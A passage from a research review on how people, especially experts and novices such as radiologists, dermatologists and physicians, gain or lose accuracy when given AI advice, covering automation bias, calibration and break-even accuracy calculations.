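The difference was largest when the software had marked nothing. Readers without the software recalled 54% of these unmarked cancers and readers with it recalled 33%, excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammograms.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching early because the lack of marks reassured them. Or they may have noticed the cancer but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it, which would be an error of judgment rather than attention. Both explanations are conjecture, since the study recorded readers' decisions but not where they looked.

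People have little reason to suspect an error when an AI fails to mark something. The readers had used the software before, in a trial where it missed about three in ten cancers. Nobody told them it would do much worse on the new set, and some of them didn't notice. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire about the new set, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

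Taking the lack of marks as reassurance also helped. Among healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, readers with the software correctly cleared 94%, and readers without it cleared 88%. The software put about two marks on a typical case, most of them false alarms, so an unmarked mammogram was a reasonable sign that a woman was healthy.

Some of the difference between the groups may be unrelated to the software's errors, because the readers who had the software may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Alberdi and colleagues didn't assign readers at random, and the group with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. But another study, reported by the medical magazine Patient Care, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Among visible masses that the software had left unmarked, radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers without its help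 and 30.1% with it. For marked masses, the software made almost no difference.

### Errors on cases that experts also find hard

An expert can only make up for an AI's weaknesses if the expert doesn't share them. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked at this by reanalysing the earlier mammography trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. In that trial, 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught.

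Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average hid gains and losses. They measured each reader's skill without the software as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. They classed a cancer as difficult if at least half the readers had missed it without the software.

| Working alone | Found among 45 easier cancers | Found among 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
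| Software | 82% | 27% |
| 44 less skilled readers | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers | 92% | 40% |

When they used the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The software usually failed to mark the difficult cancers, so it was of little use in finding them. The most skilled readers also had more room to get worse on these cancers, because they found more of them without the software than the other readers did.

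The loss among the best readers is much less certain than it looks. It amounts to about 13 decisions by six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after seeing the results. They also used the same readings to identify the best readers and to measure how far those readers fell, so part of the fall may be due to luck, an effect that Yu and colleagues found. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence because skill was only weakly related to the number of cancers found, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. In a separate analysis of the cancers that the software had missed, they found no significant effect, so the data don't directly confirm that the absence of marks caused the loss.

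The finding that the same cancers were difficult for both software and people is better supported. This overlap makes errors harder to notice, because an expert who misses something gets no warning from an AI that has missed it too. Experts who treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, like the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, may even take the shared mistake for confirmation.

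### Advice that changes the evidence people collect

In the experiments so far, people saw the same evidence whatever they did with the advice. At work, advice also affects what people observe. If an AI wrongly says that a treatment won't help some patients, doctors will give it to fewer of them and have fewer chances to discover the error.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on this question, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether that patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the treatment worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups. At the end, physicians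 rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Effective treatment | Useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if not treated | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the treatment | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the treatment | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
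| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians left 44% of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, which cut those patients' chance of recovery from 70% to 20%. In the second, they thought a useless treatment worked, and worked better for the patients the AI had recommended it for. Their effectiveness rating of 51.0 in the first experiment looks accurate, but physicians gave a similar rating when the right answer was 0, so they may have been choosing the middle of the scale.

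Physicians in the second experiment may have judged the treatment by how many recoveries they saw. On average, they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. They treated 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and saw about 8 recover. The recovery rates were about the same, but someone who remembered only the number of recoveries would think the treatment worked twice as well in the first group. To see that it did nothing, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and they had left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Physicians who gave more doses to a group also tended to rate the treatment as more effective for that group, which fits this explanation, though Vinas and colleagues note that their design can't prove it.

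In 2025, the same team had found this pattern among lay people recruited online, who also treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients and thought the treatment worked better for them. Physicians therefore seem open to the same error. But the newer experiments can't show whether physicians resisted it any better, because they included no lay people for comparison. The results also can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because only the physicians were told that the classification came from an AI.

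The experiments also gave physicians very little chance to use their medical knowledge. The disease and the treatment were fictitious, and the physicians had no patient histories, test results or account of how the treatment was supposed to work. In practice, a doctor might doubt a classification because it makes no biological sense, but here the only clue was the record of who recovered. The experiments therefore tested how well physicians learn from such records, not how well they know medicine. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better. They also accept that deferring to a classification system can be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about a disease.

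### Does responsibility shift to the machine?

Experts may also notice a problem but feel that it isn't theirs to fix. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error that come from automation bias. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or may fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. Van Zyl sees both as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the clinician to the machine. That may be true, but the article is a commentary and doesn't test it.

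The grading experiment provides some evidence. After giving their own grade, teachers rated the source of the first one on its ability, its responsibility and three other qualities. When the first grade was too harsh, ratings of ability statistically accounted for 73% of the effect of the AI label, and ratings of responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.)

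These figures are only suggestive. Teachers who left the 5 unchanged may have rated its source more highly to justify their decision. The ability ratings are also hard to interpret, because Goulas and colleagues write in one place that teachers thought the AI was less able than a colleague, and in another that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability. Teachers could also think an AI grader is responsible without feeling less responsible themselves. And since the grades had no consequences, teachers had little responsibility to pass on.

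A better test would keep the advice the same and vary who is held responsible for the result. Until someone runs this test with professionals, the idea that experts miss errors because they hand responsibility to the AI has less support than the other explanations.

### When expertise protects

Expertise seems to protect people best when the error contradicts something they know and they can check it against good evidence, as the senior residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study could. But people can leave even an obvious contradiction uncorrected if they don't look for it or have little reason to act on it. The teachers had a list of right and wrong answers beside a grade that didn't match it, and they still corrected only about half of the error.

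Expertise protects less against AI errors when experts are right but unsure. The best mammogram readers found only 40% of the difficult cancers on their own, so they probably had doubts about many of the ones they did find. If the software then failed to mark one of these, that could be enough to change their minds, whereas with an obvious cancer they would have concluded that the software was wrong. Similarly, Tschandl and colleagues' skin experts changed their diagnosis much more often when they were less confident. If better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of its remaining errors will probably fall on cases like these.

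## Does it help to know the limits of one's own knowledge?

When an AI contradicts someone, that person has to judge which of the two is more likely to be right. In a study by Tschandl and colleagues, skin experts changed their diagnosis much more often when they were unsure of it. This is a good policy only if people tend to be less sure when they are wrong than when they are right. How much people gain from advice may therefore depend on how well their confidence matches their accuracy (their calibration), as well as on how much they know.

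Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measure knowledge and calibration from the same set of answers. Their participants look at a photograph and give the probability that the person in it is over 21. An answer of 80% counts as "over 21" with 80% confidence, and an answer of 30% counts as "under 21" with 70% confidence. Then

**ability = share of answers that are right**

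**calibration = −|average confidence − ability|**

The best possible calibration score is 0. Someone who is right 65% of the time but 90% confident on average scores −25 points. Someone who is right 90% of the time but only 65% confident on average also scores −25, because the score measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Two people who know the same amount

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent of people's. Without it, Anna and Ben are each right on 65% of the questions. Anna estimates her accuracy correctly, but Ben thinks he is right 90% of the time.

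Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 65 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and an AI has an 80% chance of being right on each question, whether or not they are. For each of them, the AI will be right on 28 of the questions they get wrong (0.80 × 35) and wrong on 13 of the questions they get right (0.20 × 65). The AI is therefore right in 28 of 41 disagreements, and both would do best to switch to its answer every time. Anna knows her own accuracy, so she can work this out, and her score rises to 80%. Ben believes he is wrong on only 10 questions. He expects the AI to be right in 8 disagreements and himself in 18, so he keeps his answers and stays at 65%.

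Underconfidence does harm when the person is more accurate than the AI. Someone who is right 90% of the time but thinks they are right only 65% of the time would defer to the AI and drop to 80% accuracy. But small misjudgments may do no harm. If Ben thought he was right 75% of the time, he would still be overconfident, but he would follow the AI and do as well as Anna.

The calibration score leaves out *metacognitive sensitivity*, psychologists' term for the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and Carla is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If she can tell which are which, her average confidence will be 75%, the same as her accuracy. Dev is equally accurate but can't tell them apart, so he says 75% every time. Both have a perfect calibration score. But if the AI is right on 80% of both kinds,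 Carla can keep her own answers to the easy questions and take the AI's on the hard ones, which gives her 85%. Dev can do no better than follow the AI throughout and get 80%.

### An experiment with 160 faces

Caplin and colleagues recruited 732 Americans online to judge 160 faces, half of people aged 16 to 19 and half of people aged 23 to 26. A bonus payment gave participants a reason to report their true beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the faces and the other 239 to see none. They measured everyone's ability and calibration on the faces without AI estimates, and the AI's effect on the rest. Using separate faces avoids the distortion from luck that Yu and colleagues found.

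The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. The participants knew only that it was better than the average person and worse than the best. About four in five were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

Participants without AI were right about 65.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 6.9 points. Even so, 68% of those who saw its estimates would have done better to copy them every time. A person whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained about 2 points less from the AI, if calibration was the same. A person whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more, if ability was the same. The regression implies these gains for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each measure:

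| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who knew little and were aware of it gained the most. But ability mattered more than calibration, since people of low ability who judged their own knowledge poorly still gained more than people of high ability who judged theirs well. The AI was good enough that most people had a lot to gain by following it.

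Confidence also affected which mistakes people made. Less confident participants tended to rely on the AI too much and did relatively worse on faces where it was wrong, while more confident participants tended to rely on it too little and did relatively worse where it was right. Since the AI was usually right and most participants were overconfident, relying on it too little was probably the more common problem.

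After allowing for measured ability, better-calibrated people were no more accurate than others without AI, which suggests that calibration does not help merely because it is an indirect measure of ability. The link between calibration and gains from AI also held after the researchers corrected for measurement error and added scores on a short intelligence test. However, they randomised who saw the AI, not who was well calibrated. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read each estimate, which could explain some of their extra gain.

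### What better calibration might do to inequality

Caplin and colleagues then used the regression to simulate how AI would change the gap between stronger and weaker performers. They predicted each participant's accuracy with and without AI, and measured the gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. To see what miscalibration contributed, they repeated the calculation as if everyone's average confidence matched their accuracy exactly.

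| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

AI narrows the gap by 34% with people's actual calibration, and by 61% if everyone is perfectly calibrated. Without AI, better calibration barely changes the gap, because knowing that they are bad at judging ages doesn't make people better at it. With AI, better calibration helps the least able most, because they have the most to gain from following the AI and also tend to be the worst calibrated.

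The 61% is a projection, since nobody in the experiment became better calibrated. It assumes that improving someone's calibration would bring the same benefit that well-calibrated people seemed to get, and that this benefit grows linearly up to perfect calibration. It also concerns an AI that is better than nearly everyone. If the AI were only about as good as the average person, calibration would matter in a different way, because the more able half would need to know when to ignore the AI.

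### Do well-calibrated radiologists gain more?

Judging ages takes no special training, so the pattern might not hold for professionals. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also co-wrote the face study, looked for it among the 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment. The analysis covers 15 possible findings for each patient, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture. A radiologist's answer counts as right if it falls on the same side of 50% as the average judgment of five experts. The radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it.

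Among radiologists with the same calibration, those whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 0.685 points less from AI. Among those with the same ability, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.493 points more. These differences are small, but so was the average gain of 0.52 points.

Ability and calibration seem to hide each other's effects. When analyzed alone, ability had only half as strong a link with improvement as when the two were analyzed together, and calibration had no link (−0.009). The more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, and the coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7. Because calibration goes with larger gains and accuracy with smaller ones, an analysis of either trait alone mixes the two effects. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues found that unaided skill did not reliably predict who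 would improve.

The result depends a good deal on the choice of radiologists and the method. Martin reports 16 versions of the analysis, and calibration was statistically significant in seven of them. Some of the versions are:

| Analysis | Radiologists | Ability | Calibration | Is calibration significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 227 | −0.685 | +0.493 | Yes |
| Read different patients with and without AI | 159 | −0.748 | +0.481 | No |
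| Read the same patients under all four conditions | 33 | −0.412 | +0.153 | No |
| Read patients without AI, then again with it | 35 | −0.697 | +0.812 | Yes |
| A subsample similar to Yu and colleagues' | 140 | −0.431 | +0.337 | No |
| Every radiologist given equal weight | 227 | −0.704 | +0.501 | Narrowly not |
| Calibration checked separately in ten bands of probability | 227 | −0.655 | +0.363 | No |

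Better calibration went with larger gains in every version of the analysis, which is somewhat reassuring. The link was often not significant in smaller groups, which is unsurprising because their results are less certain. But it was also not significant in some versions that used all 227 radiologists, so the evidence for it is weaker than the main analysis suggests.

Even a firm link wouldn't show that better calibration causes radiologists to gain more from AI. Nobody changed the radiologists' calibration, and those who judged themselves accurately may also have been more careful or more willing to reconsider. Measurement error could also create part of the link, because the calibration score is calculated from accuracy, so any error in measuring a radiologist's accuracy affects both the calibration score and the measured gain. An experiment that improved some radiologists' calibration before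 giving them AI would be much more convincing.

### People who overestimate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked more directly whether people reject good advice because they overestimate themselves. In their study, 249 online participants answered each multiple-choice logic problem before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right on four of the first six problems. Participants then estimated how many of the six they had got right, and the researchers grouped them by whether the estimate was too low, correct or too high.

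| Estimate of own score | Accuracy after advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Correct | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. This fits the second column of figures, where they adopted correct advice less than half as often as the others. But we would also expect overconfident people to keep their correct answers when the AI is wrong, and this group gave up correct answers more often than the others did.

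The way He and colleagues formed the groups probably explains much of this. They asked people to estimate their scores after the advice had already affected those scores. If two people both guess that they got four problems right, but one got three and the other five, the first counts as an overestimator and the second as an underestimator, even though they rated themselves the same. Anyone who rejected right advice or accepted wrong advice scored lower, and so was more likely to count as an overestimator. The relationship is therefore partly built into the measure. Caplin and colleagues avoided this by measuring confidence and accuracy on separate faces, without AI.

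He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. These participants' self-estimates became more accurate, but the tutorial made no significant difference to overall performance on the next six problems.

### Does using AI distort people's view of what they know?

Calibration may also change when people use AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

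The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Films are full of details that nobody writes about online, and the model tended to invent answers when asked about them. In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" or gave no real answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments also scored the answers, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

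| Experiment | Payments and penalties? | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Right answers: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, participants rated their confidence | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| AI on request, reminders of the payments | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| AI advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
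| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced many answers they would have got right on their own, as well as filling gaps. Their confidence still rose, from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

Financial incentives made people consult the AI slightly less and override it more often, but didn't restore their willingness to answer "I don't know". In the experiment with reminders, the averages imply that participants lost about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it, when declining every question would have lost them nothing.

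Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone used to getting good answers from AI could reasonably expect another one, and would then have less reason to say "I don't know". The experiments show that people did not recognise a kind of question on which this AI was unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they haven't tested whether people lose track of their own knowledge when the AI is usually right. Newer models got most of the same questions right fairly often. The researchers also don't report whether people who knew the films well resisted the advice better, so we can learn little from the results about novices and experts.

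In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that an AI made people more confident even though it was wrong half the time. Participants solved seven short problems designed to have an obvious but wrong answer. Some could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

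In the first of three experiments, people without AI were right 45.8% of the time. People with access to AI were right on 71.0% of problems when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, or about 51% overall. Access to AI raised accuracy by about 5 points but average confidence by 12, from 65% to 77%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI.

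People may judge an AI-assisted answer by how polished it is. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) argues that people draw confidence from the quality of work the AI helped produce, even if their own understanding has hardly changed. Koch also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was no longer involved.

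Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with the help of GPT-4o. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. They were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers, at an average of 77 out of 100, as in their right ones, at 82. Most of them were closer to Dev than to Carla in the earlier example.

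Without AI, people who do badly on reasoning problems usually overestimate themselves more than people who do well, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants, who used AI, with 3,543 people who had taken a similar test without it in another study. Those with AI scored about three points higher, but their tendency to overestimate themselves was about twice as large, according to a statistical model. The same model showed no Dunning-Kruger effect among them. This could mean that AI lets weaker reasoners produce answers about as good as everyone else's, while almost everyone overrates the result.

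The two groups came from different studies, so some of these differences may have nothing to do with AI. The participants' optimistic estimates might also be accurate with a better model. If a newer AI had raised their scores to 17, an estimate of 16.5 would have been off by only half a point.

People who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their own scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). They may have expected to use the tool better than they did.

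Using AI may inflate confidence in some settings, but it has not been shown to cause a general loss of self-knowledge. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, people in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other intervention. The groups did not differ significantly in these errors or in how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

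### Subject knowledge and general reasoning

A person who knows little about a subject might still catch an AI's mistakes by thinking hard about its answer. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and tested whether people who reason well are less prone to it. In their first experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

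Those figures don't show how much thought people gave to the AI's answers. Participants chose when to consult the AI and did so on only about half of the problems, perhaps the ones they were stuck on. They didn't record their own answers before consulting it, so some who followed a wrong answer from the AI may not have had a better one.

Participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 77% lower for each standard deviation on this test. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but those who consulted it weren't clearly less likely to follow its answers. In the second experiment, neither trait predicted how often people followed the AI. Across all three studies, Shaw and Nave report that people who scored higher on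 the two traits surrendered less to the AI. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, since people who trusted it more followed it more in both experiments.

Motivation and feedback also helped. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. So at least some of the people who would normally have accepted a wrong answer could find the mistake.

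Good reasoners don't necessarily gain more from AI overall. In the face experiment, people gained about one point less for each standard deviation higher they scored on the intelligence test. That AI was usually right and did better than almost everyone, so being good at spotting mistakes helped less than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the AI was wrong half the time.

Reasoning can make up for missing knowledge only when the question contains the facts needed to answer it. Shaw and Nave's problems contained these facts, so anyone who worked through one carefully could discover that the AI was wrong. But someone who hasn't seen the film can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle, although thinking about it might lead them to wonder how the AI would know.

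## Who comes out ahead once gains and losses are added up?

If advice makes a person better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, the overall result depends on how often the AI is right. The formula for net gain, a(1 − h)s_R − (1 − a)h·s_W, shows where a gain turns into a loss. Setting it to zero and solving for the AI's accuracy gives

**break-even accuracy = h·s_W / (h·s_W + (1 − h)s_R)**

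The invented novice from earlier is right 60% of the time alone. When the two disagree, the novice switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time if the AI is right and 70% if it is wrong, and so breaks even when the AI is 57% accurate. The invented expert is right 85% of the time alone, switches 50% of the time if the AI is right and 20% if it is wrong, and breaks even when the AI is 69% accurate.

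| The AI is right | Novice with advice (60% alone) | Expert with advice (85% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 55.0% (−5.0) | 80.2% (−4.8) |
| 65% | 66.1% (+6.1) | 83.9% (−1.1) |
| 80% | 77.2% (+17.2) | 87.6% (+2.6) |
| 95% | 88.3% (+28.3) | 91.3% (+6.3) |

An AI that is right 65% of the time helps the novice and harms the expert. The expert is much better at resisting wrong advice but has more right answers to lose. Out of 1,000 questions, the expert is right and the AI wrong on about 298, while the AI is right and the expert wrong on about 98. If the expert switches to the AI's answer on a fifth of the 298 and half of the 98, the expert loses 60 right answers and gains 49. The novice has 210 right answers at risk and 260 wrong ones that the AI could correct, so even careless switching improves the novice's results.

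Each extra point of AI accuracy adds 0.74 points for the novice and about 0.25 for the expert, so changes in the AI's accuracy affect the novice more in either direction. For this pair, the novice loses more overall than the expert only if the AI is right less than about half the time.

Writing the break-even point as the odds of being right separates what people know from how they treat advice:

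**break-even odds = h / (1 − h) × s_W / s_R**

Someone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong has a second ratio of 1, and needs an AI at least as accurate as they are to break even. Someone who can tell good advice from bad can benefit from a less accurate AI. The expert breaks even with an AI 16 points less accurate than they are, and the novice with one only 3 points less accurate.

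These figures assume that people don't change how readily they switch as the AI gets better or worse, which is unlikely if they can see its mistakes. They also assume that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. If both are wrong together on 5% more of the questions than expected by chance, the expert's break-even point rises from 69% to about 76%, while the novice's barely changes.

### Break-even points in real experiments

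The calculation is simpler for experiments that measured accuracy with and without advice. If right advice raises people's accuracy by G points and wrong advice lowers it by L points, the break-even accuracy of the advice is L / (G + L). The table shows this value for the three experiments that reported both G and L for more and less trained people.

| Study and group | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy | AI accuracy in the experiment | Net gain |
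|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues: students | +13.0 | −9.6 | 42% | 57% | +3.3 |
| Rainey and colleagues: radiographers | +14.7 | −4.3 | 23% | 57% | +6.6 |
| Hedman and colleagues: students | +14 | −18 | 56% | 86% | +9.4 |
| Hedman and colleagues: experienced doctors | +16 | −20 | 56% | 86% | +10.9 |
| Chen and colleagues: public | +8.9 | −21.9 | 71% | 80% | +2.7 |
| Chen and colleagues: tutors | +4.5 | −14.4 | 76% | 80% | +0.7 |

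All six groups came out ahead. The better trained group gained slightly more in the two medical experiments, and the public gained slightly more in the tutoring experiment. The radiographers' low break-even point depends on about two answers that they changed for the worse. The medical gains may also be too high because of the scoring problems described earlier. If right advice helped Hedman and colleagues' participants by 5 points less than the table shows, both groups' break-even points would rise by about 10 points.

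The tutors had the smallest net gain. If the AI had been right on 75% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers had affected each group as they did in the study, the tutors would have lost slightly by using it, while the public would still have gained.

For the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, switch rates imply that the AI had to be right about 69% of the time for them to break even. That is higher than their own accuracy of 64% because they were no better than chance at choosing when to switch. The AI was accurate enough for them to benefit slightly, but a less accurate one could have made their decisions worse, even though they rarely followed its advice.

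### When the AI is more accurate than the expert

Breaking even means doing no worse than before. As AI improves, a more demanding comparison is with the AI working alone. A person improves on the AI's accuracy by keeping a right answer when the AI is wrong, and reduces it by keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right. Over 1,000 questions with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the hypothetical expert keeps 136 right answers and 60 wrong ones in this way. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the expert keeps only 34 right answers and 71 wrong ones. The more accurate AI makes so few mistakes that most refusals are errors, even though the expert is no more stubborn than before.

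The two effects balance at an AI accuracy of about 90% for the expert and 69% for the novice. So the expert does better than both the AI and their unaided self when the AI's accuracy is between 69% and 90%, while the novice does so only between 57% and 69%. Above those ranges, each would do better to copy the AI every time.

AI systems have already outperformed general physicians on some diagnostic tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in stages, as a doctor would. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents it as a step towards AI that far exceeds doctors. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials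 and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians worked without the AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have used its advice. If a physician who is right on 36% of cases had the invented expert's switch rates, and the physician's errors were independent of the AI's, the advice would raise the physician's accuracy to about 61%. That is a gain of 25 points, but still 22 points below the AI alone. When exactly one of the two was right, it would be the AI about nine times out of ten, so rejecting half of the AI's correct diagnoses would lose the physician many correct answers.

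Jackson and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to a chatbot did no better on a diagnostic reasoning task than those without it, although the chatbot outscored them when it worked alone.

The Microsoft study put doctors at a greater disadvantage than ordinary practice would. 박 notes an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Specialists might have a much higher h, and so lose less by sticking with their own diagnosis. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could show how much of the AI's advantage remains when doctors decide what to do with its advice.

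### Gains in diagnosing skin cancer

Diagnosing skin cancer is one of the few tasks that enough people with different levels of expertise have done with AI for researchers to pool the results. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined ten studies published between 2017 and 2022. It measured sensitivity, the share of cancers clinicians caught, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions they cleared.

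| Clinicians | Studies | Sensitivity: without AI → with AI | Specificity: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 6 | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% |
| Others, such as family doctors, nurses and medical students | 4 | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% |

Every group improved, and those with the least training in dermatology improved most. With AI, they did about as well as dermatologists did without it.

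Much of the difference comes from how many mistakes each group made to begin with. AI reduced false alarms by about the same proportion in every group, 36% among the least trained clinicians and 38% among both residents and dermatologists. The reduction in missed cancers varied more, at 39% among the least trained, 34% among residents and 26% among dermatologists. Novices could therefore show these results without being especially willing to follow AI.

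The evidence for this ordering is weaker than it looks. Only four studies included the least trained group and seven included dermatologists, so the groups partly faced different images and AI systems. Krakowski and colleagues advise caution about the subgroup results for this reason, and because most participants judged the same images first without AI and then with it. A second look could slightly improve anyone's diagnosis, even without AI. Only four of the 12 studies in their wider review took place in clinics. The rest gave clinicians an experimental task, often without the patient information a doctor would have.

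In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, AI working alone had a sensitivity of 92.5%, against 64.6% for generalists. In the comparison with expert dermatologists, sensitivity was 86.3% for AI and 84.2% for the dermatologists. A generalist who wanted to catch more cancers therefore had good reason to defer to the AI, while a dermatologist had little. But the AI was less specific than the generalists (66.5% against 72.8%), so copying it every time would have raised more false alarms.

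The accuracy of an AI working alone is easy to mistake for the accuracy of people who use it. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of other reviews, reports that AI assistance raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, but 92.5% was the score of the AI alone. When Krakowski and colleagues pooled studies of clinicians who actually used AI, sensitivity in the least trained group rose by 13 points, less than half of the 28-point gap between generalists and the AI alone. The two analyses used different studies, so the comparison is only approximate, but giving a person AI advice clearly doesn't have the same effect as replacing their judgment with the AI's.

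### What a count of studies leaves out

Jackson and colleagues' tally for medicine as a whole is less favourable to novices. Experts and non-experts improved by similar amounts in nine studies, non-experts improved more in six, and experts improved more in two. The tally counts each study equally, regardless of how large or uncertain its effect is.

In the nine studies, "similar" can mean either that both groups gained a good deal or that neither gained anything, so the nine are not evidence that AI helps everyone equally. They include the experiment by Goh and colleagues and the radiology study by Yu and colleagues, and according to the review, AI produced no average improvement in either. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software would need to know which kind of "similar" a study found.

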